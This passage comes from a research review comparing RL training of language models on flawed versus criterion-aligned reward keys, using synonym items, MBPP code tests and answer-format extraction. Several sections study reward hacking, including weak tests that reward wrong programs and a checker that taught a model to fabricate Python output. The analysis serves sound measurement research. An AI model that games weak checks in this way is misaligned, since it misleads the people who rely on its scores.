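The views conflict only when E and T differ on some answers and the policies being compared give those answers at different rates. Training on a key that rewards *shout* teaches the model a real mistake, and that arm should lose points under E. An arm that loses points for saying *breathe* instead of *rustle* has made no mistake. Most gaps between arms could contain both kinds of loss. "Optimise what you measure" is good advice for the first kind, but the second should be fixed by changing the measure.

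## The synonym experiment and its 18.5-point gap

The synonym experiment by Chen and colleagues produced a large gap between two arms. That gap could include both real mistakes learned from a faulty key and points lost for correct answers that the criterion leaves out. The items come from WordNet, a database of English in which lexicographers grouped words that share a meaning into sets called synsets. Each item gives a synset's definition and an example sentence, and the model must supply one English word with that meaning. Chen and colleagues used synsets with three to eight single-word members and excluded words with more than four senses.

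Every item had two keys. One was the full synset, and the other was a list by Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. The model had one attempt to list every word that fits the definition. Its lists contained 50.7% of the synset words, and 2,157 of the 2,400 lists left out at least one synset word.

The policy was Qwen2.5-3B, a smaller model from the same family. In both arms, Chen and colleagues trained it with GRPO for one pass through 2,040 items, sampling eight answers to each question. The arms had the same data, settings and KL penalty, and differed only in the key used to compute the reward. The criterion-aligned arm used the synsets, and the model-key arm used the 14-billion-parameter model's lists. Chen and colleagues then sampled 32 answers from each trained policy for each of the 360 held-out items and counted how many were in the synset. They ran the comparison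 six times with different random seeds, and the criterion-aligned arm scored higher every time.

The experiment was repeated with four other policies, including Microsoft's small model Phi-3.5-mini. Each had three runs and only eight sampled answers per item, so their averages are less precise.

| Policy | Synset score before training | Trained on the model-written key | Trained on the synset | Gap in points |
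|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 56.7% | 72.6% | 91.1% | 18.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.2% | 69.5% | 92.9% | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56.6% | 61.2% | 93.2% | 32.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 74.0% | 70.1% | 96.6% | 26.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 45.1% | 63.7% | 91.9% | 28.2 |

All five policies trained on the same model-written key, so its quality can't explain why the gap varies between them. The gap was widest for the 14-billion-parameter policy, which gained less than 5 points from training on it. After that training, 34% of the policy's rewarded answers were outside the synset, compared with 18% for the smallest Qwen policy. Chen and colleagues suggest that more capable policies are better at optimizing for whatever the key rewards, and that the 72-billion-parameter model's better starting point partly protected it. Another possible reason is that Qwen2.5-14B also wrote the key, so the words it wrongly listed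 are likely to be ones it readily gives as answers. Repeating the experiment with keys from an unrelated model would help separate these explanations.

The 72-billion-parameter policy scored almost 4 points lower after training on the model-written key than before training, when judged against the synset.

Chen and colleagues' main caveat is that WordNet leaves out some real synonyms, so the synset score measures agreement with WordNet, not semantic correctness. They therefore treat the share of rewarded answers outside the synset as an upper limit on the share that are wrong. The criterion-aligned arm also had the advantage of training on the rule that scored it. Because of this advantage and WordNet's omissions, they don't claim that the 18.5-point gap represents an equal loss in correctness.

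### Why the model-written key is not a subset

The model-written key only overlaps with the synset, although Chen and colleagues call it a subset. About a quarter of the answers it rewarded from the untrained policy were outside the synset. In a separate test on 240 items, on average only 15% of the words in the 14-billion-parameter model's lists were in the synset. Words outside the synset made up a smaller share of the rewarded answers than of the lists because the policy mostly gave common words that both keys accept.

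One of the paper's worked examples shows the overlap. The definition is "something that serves as a model or a basis for making copies", and the example sentence is "this painting is a copy of the original". The two keys contain:

- **In both keys:** archetype, original
- **In the synset only:** pilot
- **In the model-written key only:** copy, master, model, prototype, specimen, standard, template

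Chen and colleagues count the seven words in the last group as over-inclusions. *Copy* clearly is one, since a copy is what someone makes from the original. But *master* is a good answer, because recording engineers call the original from which they make copies the master. Its absence from the synset is a false negative, and the model-written key is right. The synset has the opposite problem with *pilot*, which WordNet lists even though few people would say that a painting is a copy of the pilot.

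If the model's key is a subset of the synset, it could lower the model-key arm's score only through slow learning or poor transfer to new items. If the key includes answers outside the synset, training can also reward the policy for giving them, and the gap would then remain even if training continued until the policy earned full reward. Whether the points lost this way reflect worse answers depends on how many of these extras resemble *copy* and how many resemble *master*.

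### Bounding the gap in correctness

Chen and colleagues give a simple formula for this question. Let a be the share of the model-key arm's answers outside the synset that are in fact correct, and let r be the same share for the criterion-aligned arm. If every word in a synset is also correct, then:

correctness of the model-key arm = 0.726 + 0.274a

correctness of the criterion-aligned arm = 0.911 + 0.089r

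The first number in each line is the arm's synset score, and the number before a or r is the share of its answers outside the synset. Subtracting one line from the other gives the gap in correctness:

gap = 0.185 + 0.089r − 0.274a

These are the six-run averages. The formula in the paper uses averages from the first three runs, 0.722 and 0.913, which give nearly the same results.

| a | r | Model-key arm | Criterion-aligned arm | Gap in points |
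|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 72.6% | 91.1% | 18.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 78.1% | 92.9% | 14.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 86.3% | 92.9% | 6.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 94.5% | 98.2% | 3.7 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 91.8% | 92.0% | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 94.5% | 92.9% | −1.6 |
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 91.1% | −8.9 |

If a equals r, the gap is 0.185(1 − a). It shrinks as more of the answers outside the synset are correct, because the model-key arm has three times as many of these answers and gains more from any given rate of correctness. The arms tie if all of these answers are correct; otherwise, the criterion-aligned arm stays ahead.

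The order reverses when a exceeds 0.675 + 0.325r. If none of the criterion-aligned arm's answers outside the synset are correct, just over two-thirds of the model-key arm's must be. Chen and colleagues overstate this requirement when they say that the model-key arm's answers outside the synset would have to be "almost entirely valid" and the other arm's almost entirely invalid. In their example of a gap that survives, a = 0.7 and r = 0.1, the criterion-aligned arm leads by about half a point on the three-run averages and 0.2 points on the six-run averages. Raising a to 0.71 reverses the order.

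The requirement is stricter for the other policies. If r is zero, a would have to exceed 0.77 for the 7-billion-parameter policy, 0.78 for Phi-3.5-mini, 0.82 for the 14-billion-parameter policy and 0.89 for the largest. The phrase "almost entirely valid" fairly describes the last case.

Under the formula, the gap in correctness can also be wider than the gap in score. This happens if r is more than about three times a, because the criterion-aligned arm then gains more from its answers outside the synset than the model-key arm does, even though it has fewer of them.

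### How often answers outside the synset are correct

Without human judgements of these answers, a and r are unknown, but studies of other word lists give some idea of what to expect. In *Swords*, Lee, Donahue and colleagues (2021) asked up to ten people whether they would use a given word in place of another in a particular sentence. Some of the candidate words came from an earlier collection of substitutes that people had listed from memory, and others came from a thesaurus. Of the words that more than half of the judges accepted, 42.5% came only from the thesaurus. The lists written from memory had therefore missed many good substitutes, which tended to be less common words.

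The same study also gives reasons to expect low values of a and r. Of the words that people had listed from memory, 75.7% failed to win majority support from the judges. In "Listen, man, he's not there!", four people had suggested *kid* for *man*, but none of the judges would use it. The thesaurus suggestions did no better. Each target word had about 61 candidates from the two sources combined, and the judges accepted only about four. A word that is close in meaning is often wrong in a given sentence, and the extras in a model-written key may be mostly such words.

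However, those judges applied a stricter test than the WordNet task does. They had to say whether they would use the word if they were writing the sentence, whereas the synonym experiment's prompt asks for a word with the given meaning. *Prototype* fits the definition in the worked example better than it fits the sentence about the painting. A judge who went by the definition would accept more answers outside the synset, which would raise both a and r and probably narrow the gap. We therefore have to define T before we can measure either share.

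In *Misalignment of Semantic Relation Knowledge between WordNet and Human Intuition* (2024), Cao, Teufel and colleagues asked 48 people to complete phrases such as "a ___ is similar to a ___" with one noun already filled in. They analysed 28,494 of the resulting word pairs, which covered six relations, including synonymy. WordNet had no direct link between the two words in more than 60% of the pairs. That isn't WordNet's error rate for synonyms, because only some of the pairs were meant to be synonyms, and two things can be similar without their names being synonyms. Of the synonym pairs, 20% were in WordNet under a different relation, such as a general term paired with a more specific one.

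The synonym pairs that people gave most consistently were in WordNet, which suggests that it mostly omits words that come to mind less easily. Policies that favour common words should therefore produce these missing words less often than their number would suggest.

None of this determines a or r, but the training gives a reason to expect a to be larger. The model-written key rewarded some good words that WordNet lacks, such as *master*, which encouraged the model-key arm to keep giving them. The criterion-aligned arm got no reward for *master*, and training pushed it away from that word as it did from *copy*. That arm's remaining answers outside the synset may come largely from items where the policy doesn't know a suitable word, and those answers are more likely to be wrong. But the model-written key also rewarded *copy*, which lowers a. The order would reverse only if a were far above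 r. If r were 0.3, a would need to exceed 0.77.

### Errors in the synset and answers in the prompt

The formula assumes that every synset member is correct. Cao and colleagues describe earlier work in which feedback from WordNet users revealed wrong and missing words in synsets. The criterion-aligned arm earned reward for producing any such wrong word, while the model-key arm earned it only if the 14-billion-parameter model had listed the same word.

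Small errors of this kind would make a reversal easier. If 10% of the criterion-aligned arm's synset answers were wrong, compared with 5% of the model-key arm's, the lead would fall from 18.5 to 13.0 points before counting any correct answers outside the synset. With r at zero, the order would then reverse once a exceeded 0.48, instead of 0.675 in the original formula. These error rates are invented, but they show that checking only the answers outside the synset wouldn't be enough.

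The prompt can also give away an answer, because an example sentence in WordNet normally contains one of the synset's own words. The sentence about the painting contains *original*, which is in both keys. A policy could therefore score well by copying the right word from the sentence. Copying earns credit very consistently under the synset, but under the model-written key it earns credit only when that key includes the word. This could help explain why all five policies rose from between 45% and 74% on the synset to between 91% and 97%.

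Repeating *original* gives a correct answer, so the habit wouldn't inflate the score as a measure of semantic correctness. The score would still be a misleading measure of vocabulary, because the policy would have learned where to find the answer. Removing the example sentences from the held-out prompts would show how much each arm depends on them.

### Scoring both arms on both keys

If the gap came only from training on the test, each arm should do best on the key it trained on. Chen and colleagues report both arms' scores on the synset but not on the model-written key. Two other published rates are enough to calculate the missing scores. The omission rate is the share of a policy's synset answers that the model-written key leaves out. The pollution rate is the share of its answers on the model-written key that are outside the synset.

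Both arms' omission and pollution rates refer to the model-written key, as the calculation requires. Chen and colleagues define pollution as answers that this key rewards and the synset rejects. The criterion-aligned arm's own reward key is the synset, so its rates would be zero if measured against that key, but its published rates are 15.6% for omission and 4.1% for pollution.

For the model-key arm, the steps are:

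1. Its synset score is 72.6%, and 12.1% of those answers are missing from the model-written key. That is 8.8% of all its answers, which leaves 63.8% on both keys.
2. Its pollution rate is 17.9%, so the answers on both keys make up the other 82.1% of its answers on the model-written key.
3. Its score on the model-written key is therefore 63.8 ÷ 0.821, or 77.7%.

The same steps for the untrained policy and the criterion-aligned arm give the rest of this table.

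| Share of answers (calculated from rounded averages) | Before training | Model-key arm | Criterion-aligned arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| On both keys | 50.3% | 63.8% | 76.9% |
| In the synset only | 6.4% | 8.8% | 14.2% |
| On the model-written key only | 18.1% | 13.9% | 3.3% |
| On neither key | 25.2% | 13.5% | 5.6% |
| **Score on the synset** | 56.7% | 72.6% | 91.1% |
| **Score on the model-written key** | 68.4% | 77.7% | 80.2% |
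| **Score on the union of both keys** | 74.8% | 86.5% | 94.4% |

Only the synset scores are published results; the other figures are calculations. An average of ratios can differ slightly from a ratio of averages, so small differences may not be reliable. When the calculation is repeated for each run, using that run's score and pollution rate but the average omission rate, the criterion-aligned arm leads on the model-written key in all six pairs, by 0.7 to 3.5 points. The smallest lead is within the method's likely error.

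The model-key arm appears to score slightly lower than the criterion-aligned arm even on its own reward key. The criterion-aligned arm leads by 18.5 points when the scoring key is the synset and by 2.5 when it is the model-written list, so the choice of key accounts for most of the lead's size. The order of the arms is the same on both keys and on their union, so the choice of key doesn't account for it.

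This result also shows that the model-key arm had not learned all it could from its reward, because a policy that never trained on the model-written key scored higher under that key on new items. The synsets may be easier to learn from, particularly if they reward repeating a word from the prompt. Some of the 18.5 points would then come from the model-key arm learning its task less well, and not from the two keys rewarding different answers.

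Answers on both keys are the most likely to be correct, because WordNet's editors and a language model both listed them. The agreement isn't proof, since the model may have learned some of WordNet's mistakes from its training text. The criterion-aligned arm gives answers on both keys 13.1 points more often.

The table also narrows the plausible values of a and r. About 51% of the model-key arm's answers outside the synset are on the model-written key, compared with 37% for the criterion-aligned arm. Suppose an answer's chance of being correct depends only on its row in the table. If every answer found only on the model-written key is correct and every answer on neither key is wrong, then a is 0.51 and r is 0.37, and the criterion-aligned arm still leads by 7.9 points, the same as its lead on the union.

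Under the same assumption, less extreme rates give a similar result. If 95% of answers on both keys are correct, 80% of those in the synset only, 50% of those on the model-written key only and 20% of those on neither, the gap in correctness is 9.9 points, about half the published gap. Reversing the order of the arms would take an odd combination of rates, such as every answer found only in the synset being wrong, every other answer on either key being right, and nearly a third of the answers on neither key being right. The order could also reverse if the arms gave different words within the same row and the model-key arm's words were much better, which the table can't rule out.

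The criterion-aligned arm's gain over the untrained policy is more open to doubt than its lead over the other arm. Its synset score rose by 34.4 points, of which 19.6 match a fall in answers that neither key accepts and 14.8 match a fall in answers found only on the model-written key. The 19.6 points are probably mostly improvement. The 14.8 points reflect improvement where the policy stopped answering *copy*, but where it stopped answering *master*, its score rose without any gain in correctness.

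## The code experiment with weak and strong tests

Zhang ran the same kind of two-arm comparison on Python programs and found almost no gap between the arms. The tasks come from MBPP (Mostly Basic Python Problems), a collection of short exercises, each with a description and about three tests. An extension called MBPP+ adds about 105 tests per task, some with very large or unusual inputs.

Zhang trained two arms from Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, a small open coding model. The weak-test arm earned reward for programs that passed the original tests, and the strong-test arm for programs that passed the extra tests. Zhang trained each arm with GRPO on the same 250 tasks for 400 steps, with five random seeds. Every trained model then wrote eight programs for each of 292 new tasks, 128 from MBPP and 164 from HumanEval. Zhang scored all of these programs with the extra tests for the new tasks, so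 the strong-test arm is the criterion-aligned arm.

Neither test suite contains the other, but only 1.4% of the programs that earned reward in the strong-test runs failed the weak tests. The weak tests are therefore close to the case in which the reward key accepts every program that meets the criterion, plus some that don't.

### Higher reward, almost the same score

During training, the weak-test arm collected 8.37 points more reward than the strong-test arm. On the new tasks, it scored 0.20 points lower.

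Most of the difference in reward probably comes from scoring the two arms with different tests rather than from training. Before any training, 15.3% of the Qwen model's programs that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. Under a stricter count, the arms are nearly equal even on the training tasks, where 50.0% of the weak-test arm's programs passed both suites and 50.4% of the strong-test arm's programs passed the extra tests.

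Zhang concludes that developers should measure a model on tasks it hasn't trained on, because the extra 8.37 points don't appear there. But for the weak-test arm, the held-out evaluation changed both the tasks and the scoring rule. The near tie on the training tasks suggests that the new scoring rule removed the inflation. If Zhang had scored the new tasks with their original tests, wrong programs would probably have passed there too.

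### What a non-inferiority test shows

A small difference between two arms can mean that they perform equally well or that the experiment is too small to tell them apart. An ordinary significance test can't settle this, because failing to find a difference isn't evidence that there is none. In a non-inferiority test, the researcher chooses the largest acceptable loss, called the margin, and assumes that the true loss is at least that large. An arm passes the test only if the data rule that assumption out.

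Before collecting the data, Zhang preregistered a margin of 1.5 points for the gap, which is the strong-test arm's score minus the weak-test arm's. The gap's one-sided 95% upper bound was 0.75 points, so Zhang could reject a loss of 1.5 points or more. Five other ways of calculating the bound gave values of up to 1.07 points.

This doesn't show that the gap is zero. Zhang notes that five seeds per arm can't reliably detect true gaps between about 0.2 and 1.5 points. The margin is also generous compared with the gains from training, which were 2.3 to 2.9 points on the new MBPP tasks and 1.6 to 1.7 points on HumanEval, or about 2 points overall. The weak-test arm could have lost most of that overall gain and still met the margin, and even a loss of 0.75 points would be more than a third of the gain.

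An average can also hide losses on particular tasks. Zhang found 47 new MBPP tasks on which the untrained model had written programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. The strong-test arm finished 1.60 points ahead on these tasks and level on the other 81. However, five tasks account for 60% of that lead, Zhang chose the comparison after seeing the data, and the difference was in the opposite direction in a replication with another model.

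The test also bounds only the gap in score on the extra tests. The gap in semantic correctness could be larger or smaller, depending on how often the extra tests are wrong.

### Which of the rewarded programs were wrong

Training in the weak-test arm produced 2,821 false positives, meaning programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. Zhang checked all of them under written rules and verified 47.57% as wrong. The 95% interval is wide, from 36.4% to 60.5%, because the false positives cluster in certain tasks.

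Many of the others failed because of faults in the extra tests:

- **A buggy reference solution.** One task asks for the longest run of capital letters in a string. MBPP+ takes its expected answers from a reference solution that overwrites the longest run found so far with the latest one. For "Aaa", the tests require 0, but the correct answer is 1. Of the 102 extra tests, 48 require answers that a correct program doesn't give.
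- **Invalid inputs.** A task that requires whole numbers has three tests with decimal-format inputs such as 1e7, which crash correct programs.
- **An unstated requirement.** A task says to remove names that start with a lowercase letter. The reference solution also checks that the remaining letters are lowercase, so programs that follow the description fail 38 of 111 tests.
- **An undefined case.** A task about balanced brackets includes an empty string, and the description doesn't say whether that counts as balanced.

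Some other programs gave the right answers but ran too slowly on the large inputs. Whether they belong in T depends on whether the task requires speed.

The wrong share was 68.84% under the first version of the rules and fell as Zhang found more faults of these kinds. Each new rule could only reduce the number of programs counted as wrong, so the final figure is less likely to include programs that failed because of a bad test. The mean wrong share across tasks is 81%, much higher than the share across programs, because a few tasks with faulty tests produced many of the programs not counted as wrong. On a typical task with false positives, most of them were real mistakes.

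The strong tests are therefore a better criterion than the weak ones, but they still differ from T. On the capital-letters task, the strong-test arm could earn reward only by reproducing the reference solution's mistake. Learning that mistake wouldn't help with a different function, which may be why training on these faults gave the arm no visible advantage on new tasks. The audit also can't detect the strong tests' own false positives, which are wrong programs that pass both suites.

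### Faulty tests in larger benchmarks

The same faults occur in benchmarks that companies use to evaluate their newest models. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) describes an audit of SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark whose tasks come from the history of real software projects. A model must add a feature so that new tests pass and existing functions still work. Frontier models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

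An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Software agents then investigated each one, and a researcher made the final decision, classifying 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) as broken. A separate review with five engineers per task found 249 broken tasks (34.1%). Some tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, so they rejected correct work, while others checked too little of the requested feature and passed incomplete work. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation to use the benchmark.

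These faults don't just lower scores. If the engineers' count is right, a model that passed every sound task and no broken one would score 65.9%. A model that scores 80.3% must therefore pass broken tasks that make up at least 14.4% of the benchmark. The engineers identified insufficient tests as the most common fault in only 9.4% of the benchmark, so the model must also pass some tasks with other faults, such as unstated requirements. It may have guessed those requirements or seen the original code during training.

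OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* had recommended SWE-bench Pro only in February 2026. For that earlier audit, OpenAI examined the 27.6% of SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of those tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions. An audit that starts from failures is good at finding correct programs that tests reject, but it will miss most wrong programs that tests accept. Zhang's audit has the opposite bias because it starts from programs that earned reward.

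Neither OpenAI audit trained a model on the faulty tests. The audits show that the tests sometimes misjudge semantic correctness, but not that training on them pushes a model towards solutions that the tests misgrade.

### Mistakes from before training

Without training anything, Zhang could predict on which tasks the weak tests would reward wrong programs. The untrained model wrote 16 programs for each task. A task's leakiness was the share of programs that failed the extra tests, among those that passed the original ones. Across 216 tasks, leakiness had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of programs rewarded during training that were false positives. Controlling for difficulty barely changed the correlation.

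The check is less reliable for showing that a task has no leaks. Programs written during training exposed leaks in 74 tasks where the check had found none, because 16 samples are too few to reveal every mistake. The check is still useful for deciding which tests to fix, since 18 of the 250 tasks produced about half of the false positives.

Two other small models gave similar results:

| | Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | Llama-3.2-1B |
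|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between leakiness and later false positives | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| False positives among rewarded programs, leaky tasks minus clean tasks | 43.8 points | 45.6 points | 34.4 points |
| Share of false positives that the audit verified as wrong | 47.6% | 45.4% | 62.8% |
| Weak-test arm: training programs that passed both suites | 50.0% | 36.8% | 35.5% |
| Strong-test arm: training programs that passed the extra tests | 50.4% | 37.0% | 36.3% |

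Llama's high wrong share is the least certain, because Zhang audited its programs less thoroughly. Its results on new MBPP tasks were also more uncertain and didn't meet the 1.5-point margin, so the evidence for a small held-out gap is weaker than the evidence about where false positives occur.

A correct program and a wrong one that passes the weak tests receive the same advantage, as with *whisper* and *rustle*. In 11.9% of the Qwen model's groups with at least one passing program, every passing program failed the extra tests, so only these false positives received a positive advantage. Training could have made such programs more common.

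Zhang found no sign that false positives became more common during training. They made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter and 15.2% in the last. Zhang also found no growth in new 800-step runs with the DeepSeek and Llama models, although a slow rise could have gone undetected in the Llama runs. The mistakes mostly predated training. On nine of 11 tasks with persistent false positives, the typical wrong output was at least as common among the untrained models' false positives as among those of the trained models. That count ranges from seven to ten depending on how Zhang combines the models.

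Zhang describes this as selection of existing errors, meaning that the weak tests let through mistakes the model already makes and training doesn't teach it new ones. This matches Mroueh's ideal update, in which accepted answers keep their proportions. Moya and colleagues identified a condition under which accepted answers get worse, but it doesn't seem to hold here. Zhang compared false positives with correct programs of similar length in the DeepSeek and Llama models and found no detectable difference in how much training had raised their log-probabilities.

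A constant share of false positives inflates a score more than it inflates a gain in that score. If 15% of the programs that pass the weak tests fail the extra tests, whatever the score, then a weak-test score of 60% includes 9 points of false positives. A rise to 70% adds only 1.5 more, so 8.5 of the 10 points gained come from programs that pass both suites. The gain would be much more misleading if the share of false positives rose with the score.

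### Persistent errors and random ones

Zhang's false positives are persistent, like *rustle* on the synonym key, but most theory about faulty rewards concerns random errors. If random errors aren't too frequent, a correct program still earns more on average than an incorrect one.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) quantifies this with Youden's index, J = 1 − f − n, where f is the false-positive rate and n the false-negative rate. Random scoring errors shrink the training signal by a factor of J. If J is positive, wrong answers die out, and the errors mainly slow learning. If J is zero, training favors neither correct nor wrong answers, and if J is negative, wrong answers take over. The weak tests have a positive J overall, since they reject many wrong programs and few correct ones. But a wrong program that always passes gets the same reward as a correct one, so training does not favor the correct one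 over it. That may be why Zhang's false positives persisted in the Qwen and Llama runs and declined only slightly in the DeepSeek runs.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested random errors on MBPP with Qwen3 8B, a larger model. In their main experiment, they reversed the test results for a whole group of programs with probability p, drawing again each time the model saw the task. A reversal turns the advantages A into −A, so the average advantage is

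(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A

At p = 0.2, the average push is 60% as strong but still points in the right direction. The average score from two late evaluations stayed within 1 point of the score from error-free training at tested error rates up to 20%, and within about 2 points at 30%. These estimates are rough. At 20%, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Plesner and colleagues state that their controlled errors don't represent persistent blind spots, so their results can't explain why Zhang's gap was small.

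Random errors in the rewards can also badly harm some models. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments by Lv and colleagues in which reversing the rewards for 40% of questions lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on a mathematics benchmark by about 4 points. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards for 30% were reversed, even though J was still 0.4.

Corrections designed for random errors don't remove persistent ones. One method from Cai and colleagues replaces the reward R with

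(R − f) ÷ (1 − f − n)

With f = 0.1 and n = 0.2, an accepted answer receives a reward of 1.29 and a rejected one −0.14. In experiments with random errors at these rates, training with this correction came close to training with error-free rewards. But the formula gives every accepted answer the same reward, including a wrong program that always passes the tests.

Persistent errors can do far more damage than Zhang observed. Egashira and colleagues trained models on arithmetic with a checker that accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model mostly added it to valid reasoning, but stopped improving early. When the word was "python", the model learned to write Python-like code and make up its output, and its accuracy fell to almost zero. Answers containing "python" scored below average under the true reward, so rewarding the word also rewarded a bad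 method.

The word "python" earned reward on every question, whereas a leak in the tests for one MBPP task usually helps the policy only on that task. This probably limited the harm in Zhang's experiment. Gupta and Joshi therefore classify the errors in that experiment as ones the policy can't exploit. The policy did earn reward from these errors, but it apparently found no general way to produce more of them.

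### Why the synonym gap was larger

The weak-test arm finished 0.20 points behind, while the model-key arm in the synonym experiment finished 18.5 points behind. The two experiments differ in several ways, so comparing them can suggest causes but can't isolate one.

The frequency of wrongly rewarded answers is unlikely to explain the difference by itself. Before training, about 15% of the programs that passed the weak tests failed the strong ones. The corresponding rate for Chen and colleagues was 25.8%, which is not nearly high enough to account for a gap 90 times as large.

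A bigger difference is how much training on the criterion could improve the score. The synset arm gained 34.4 points, and the arm with the model-written key gained 15.9. Both code arms gained only about 2 points, so even if the weak tests had prevented all learning, the gap between them would have been about 2 points.

The synonym criterion was probably easier to learn because it had patterns that carried over to new items, such as the prompt's example sentence usually containing the synset word. The strong tests for 250 programming tasks offer no comparable shortcut. Learning to handle an empty list in one function may help with another, but a small model still has to work out which cases each new task involves.

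The weak tests and the model-written synonym key also differ in the direction of their errors. The weak tests almost never reject a program that the strong tests accept, so nearly any program that earned reward in the strong-test arm would also earn it in the weak-test arm. The synonym key both accepted wrong words and rejected right ones. On some items it could do both, which pushes the policy away from the correct answer. A study by Zhu and Kang, which Gupta and Joshi cite, did this deliberately by replacing correct mathematics answers with a model's own wrong answers. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

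Errors were also more widespread in the synonym key. Zhang found measurable leaks in only 77 of the 250 training tasks, so both code arms received nearly the same reward on most tasks. About nine in ten of the model-written synonym lists omitted at least one synset word, so the two synonym arms received conflicting rewards on far more of their training items.

Zhang's models were also small, with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and wrote short programs. In the synonym experiment, the larger Qwen policies all had wider gaps than the smallest one. Stronger tests may therefore help more with larger models or longer tasks. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) notes that the Arctic-SWE project strengthened the tests in three collections of software-engineering tasks and reported better results from training. Those tasks require changes to whole software projects,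 where a weak test leaves much more of the program unchecked than in a short MBPP function.

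## Gains that come from format, partial credit and answer extraction

A scoring program has to find the final answer in a model's output, which for a mathematics problem can be several paragraphs of reasoning, before it can compare that answer with the key. An output therefore earns credit only if it has the expected format, the extractor (the part of the program that finds the answer) picks out an answer, and that answer matches the key. Training on the full criterion rewards progress on any of these conditions, and a model can learn to meet the first two without getting better at answering the questions.

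### Finding an answer and matching it

Call an output extractable if it meets the first two conditions. Then:

score = P(extractable) × P(match given extractable)

Suppose an untrained model puts 45% of its answers in the required box, and 60% of the boxed answers match the key. Its score is 27%. After training, it boxes 90% of its answers, and 60% of those still match. Its score doubles to 54% only because it boxes more answers.

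Whether correctness also doubled depends on the outputs without a box. If the model stated an answer in the text of each one and was right 60% of the time, correctness was 60% all along, and the whole 27-point gain is inflation, because the extractor had been missing right answers. If those outputs instead hit the length limit before reaching any answer, correctness rose from 27% to 54%. The two factors are identical in both cases, so someone has to read the outputs to find out which one applies.

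The second factor, the accuracy of the extracted answers, can also change even if the model's answers stay the same. Suppose the model boxes 45% of its answers, and 70% of the boxed answers and 50% of the unboxed ones are right. If training only teaches it to box every answer, the second factor falls from 70% to 59%, because the extractor now also finds the answers to the harder questions.

### The same answers in a different place

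In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) measured how much of the gain in some released models comes from moving answers into a box. The models were trained with RLVR on mathematics, and Lyu tested them and their base models on multiple-choice questions from other fields. Lyu scored every output twice. The first scoring used extractors copied from public code, some of which read only boxed answers. The second used the same extractor for every output, and it also accepted answers stated in the text, such as "The correct answer is B".

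On 500 questions from ARC-Challenge, a science benchmark, one model gained 30.6 points when scored with a box-only extractor. The gain was 9.8 points when the same outputs were scored with the common extractor, so 20.8 points came from format. Across 46 comparisons on four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, the average gain was 22.5 points with the public extractors and 4.0 with the common one. Format accounted for 82% of the gain measured with the public extractors (95% interval 77% to 87%). When language models read a sample of the outputs in place of the common extractor, format's share was 77%.

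These percentages don't estimate the inflation in published scores. Lyu applied some extractors to benchmarks that the extractors' own repositories don't use them for. The 82% also includes only comparisons with a clearly positive reported gain, and it falls to 75% if every comparison with a non-zero gain is included. The effect requires a base model that leaves many answers outside the box. On ordinary mathematics problems, where both models boxed 96% to 97% of their readable answers, the box-only extractors showed almost no format gain. The same was true of a 32-billion-parameter pair trained with a different recipe.

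Following an instruction to box the answer has some value, particularly to a user whose software reads only the box. But even when the prompt gave that instruction, format accounted for 79% of the gain. The models had become better at following the instruction, but not much better at choosing the right option.

Using the same answer extractor for both models is a control that is easy to run, because it needs only stored outputs. The extractor must work about equally well on both models' outputs, or it introduces a bias of its own. Lyu's extractor found an answer in 87% of the base models' outputs and 88% of the trained models', and the rest were counted as wrong.

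### Rewarding format alone

Another control is a format-only arm, in which the model is rewarded for using the required format whether or not its answer is correct. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B for any output with a non-empty box. The model's MATH-500 score rose by 13.8 points, compared with 29.1 points when the reward required a correct answer.

A small 2026 experiment had a very different result. It trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on 100 problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, with a prompt that asked for the final answer between tags. A reward for the tags alone raised format compliance from 0.438 to 1.000, while accuracy, judged by the last number in the output, fell from 0.228 to 0.025. Most of the drop in accuracy happened within 20 steps, and compliance had reached 0.968 by then. Nearly every output then earned the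 same reward, which left almost no gradient to restore accuracy.

A model trained only on the format reward can therefore be a poor baseline. If that training makes its answers worse, subtracting its score from that of the model trained on the full reward overstates how much the correctness signal contributed. Safer baselines are the untrained model with a prompt that demonstrates the format, or a model briefly tuned on its own answers rewritten in that format, as long as the rewriting changes only their format.

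In the same experiment, another arm earned reward only if the number between the tags was correct. Its score under that rule rose from 0.100 to 0.270, and its format compliance rose from 0.417 to 0.890. Dividing score by compliance gives the second factor, which rose from 0.24 to 0.30. With x for the extractable share and m for the matching share, the gain splits into

(change in x × average m) + (change in m × average x)

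The first term, format, accounts for 12.8 points of the 17-point gain, or about three quarters, and the second accounts for the other 4.2. With the last-number extractor, the score rises only 1.7 points, from 0.265 to 0.282, which also suggests that most of the gain comes from format.

Of three extractors, the last-number rule also agreed most closely with a language model judge on 500 outputs. Its F1 was 0.938, compared with 0.813 for a lenient rule that accepts the right number anywhere and 0.473 for the tag rule. But when each rule was used as the training reward, the judge scored the model trained on the last-number rule lowest, at 0.320, compared with 0.460 for the untrained model, 0.460 for the model trained on the lenient rule and 0.480 for the one trained on the tag rule.

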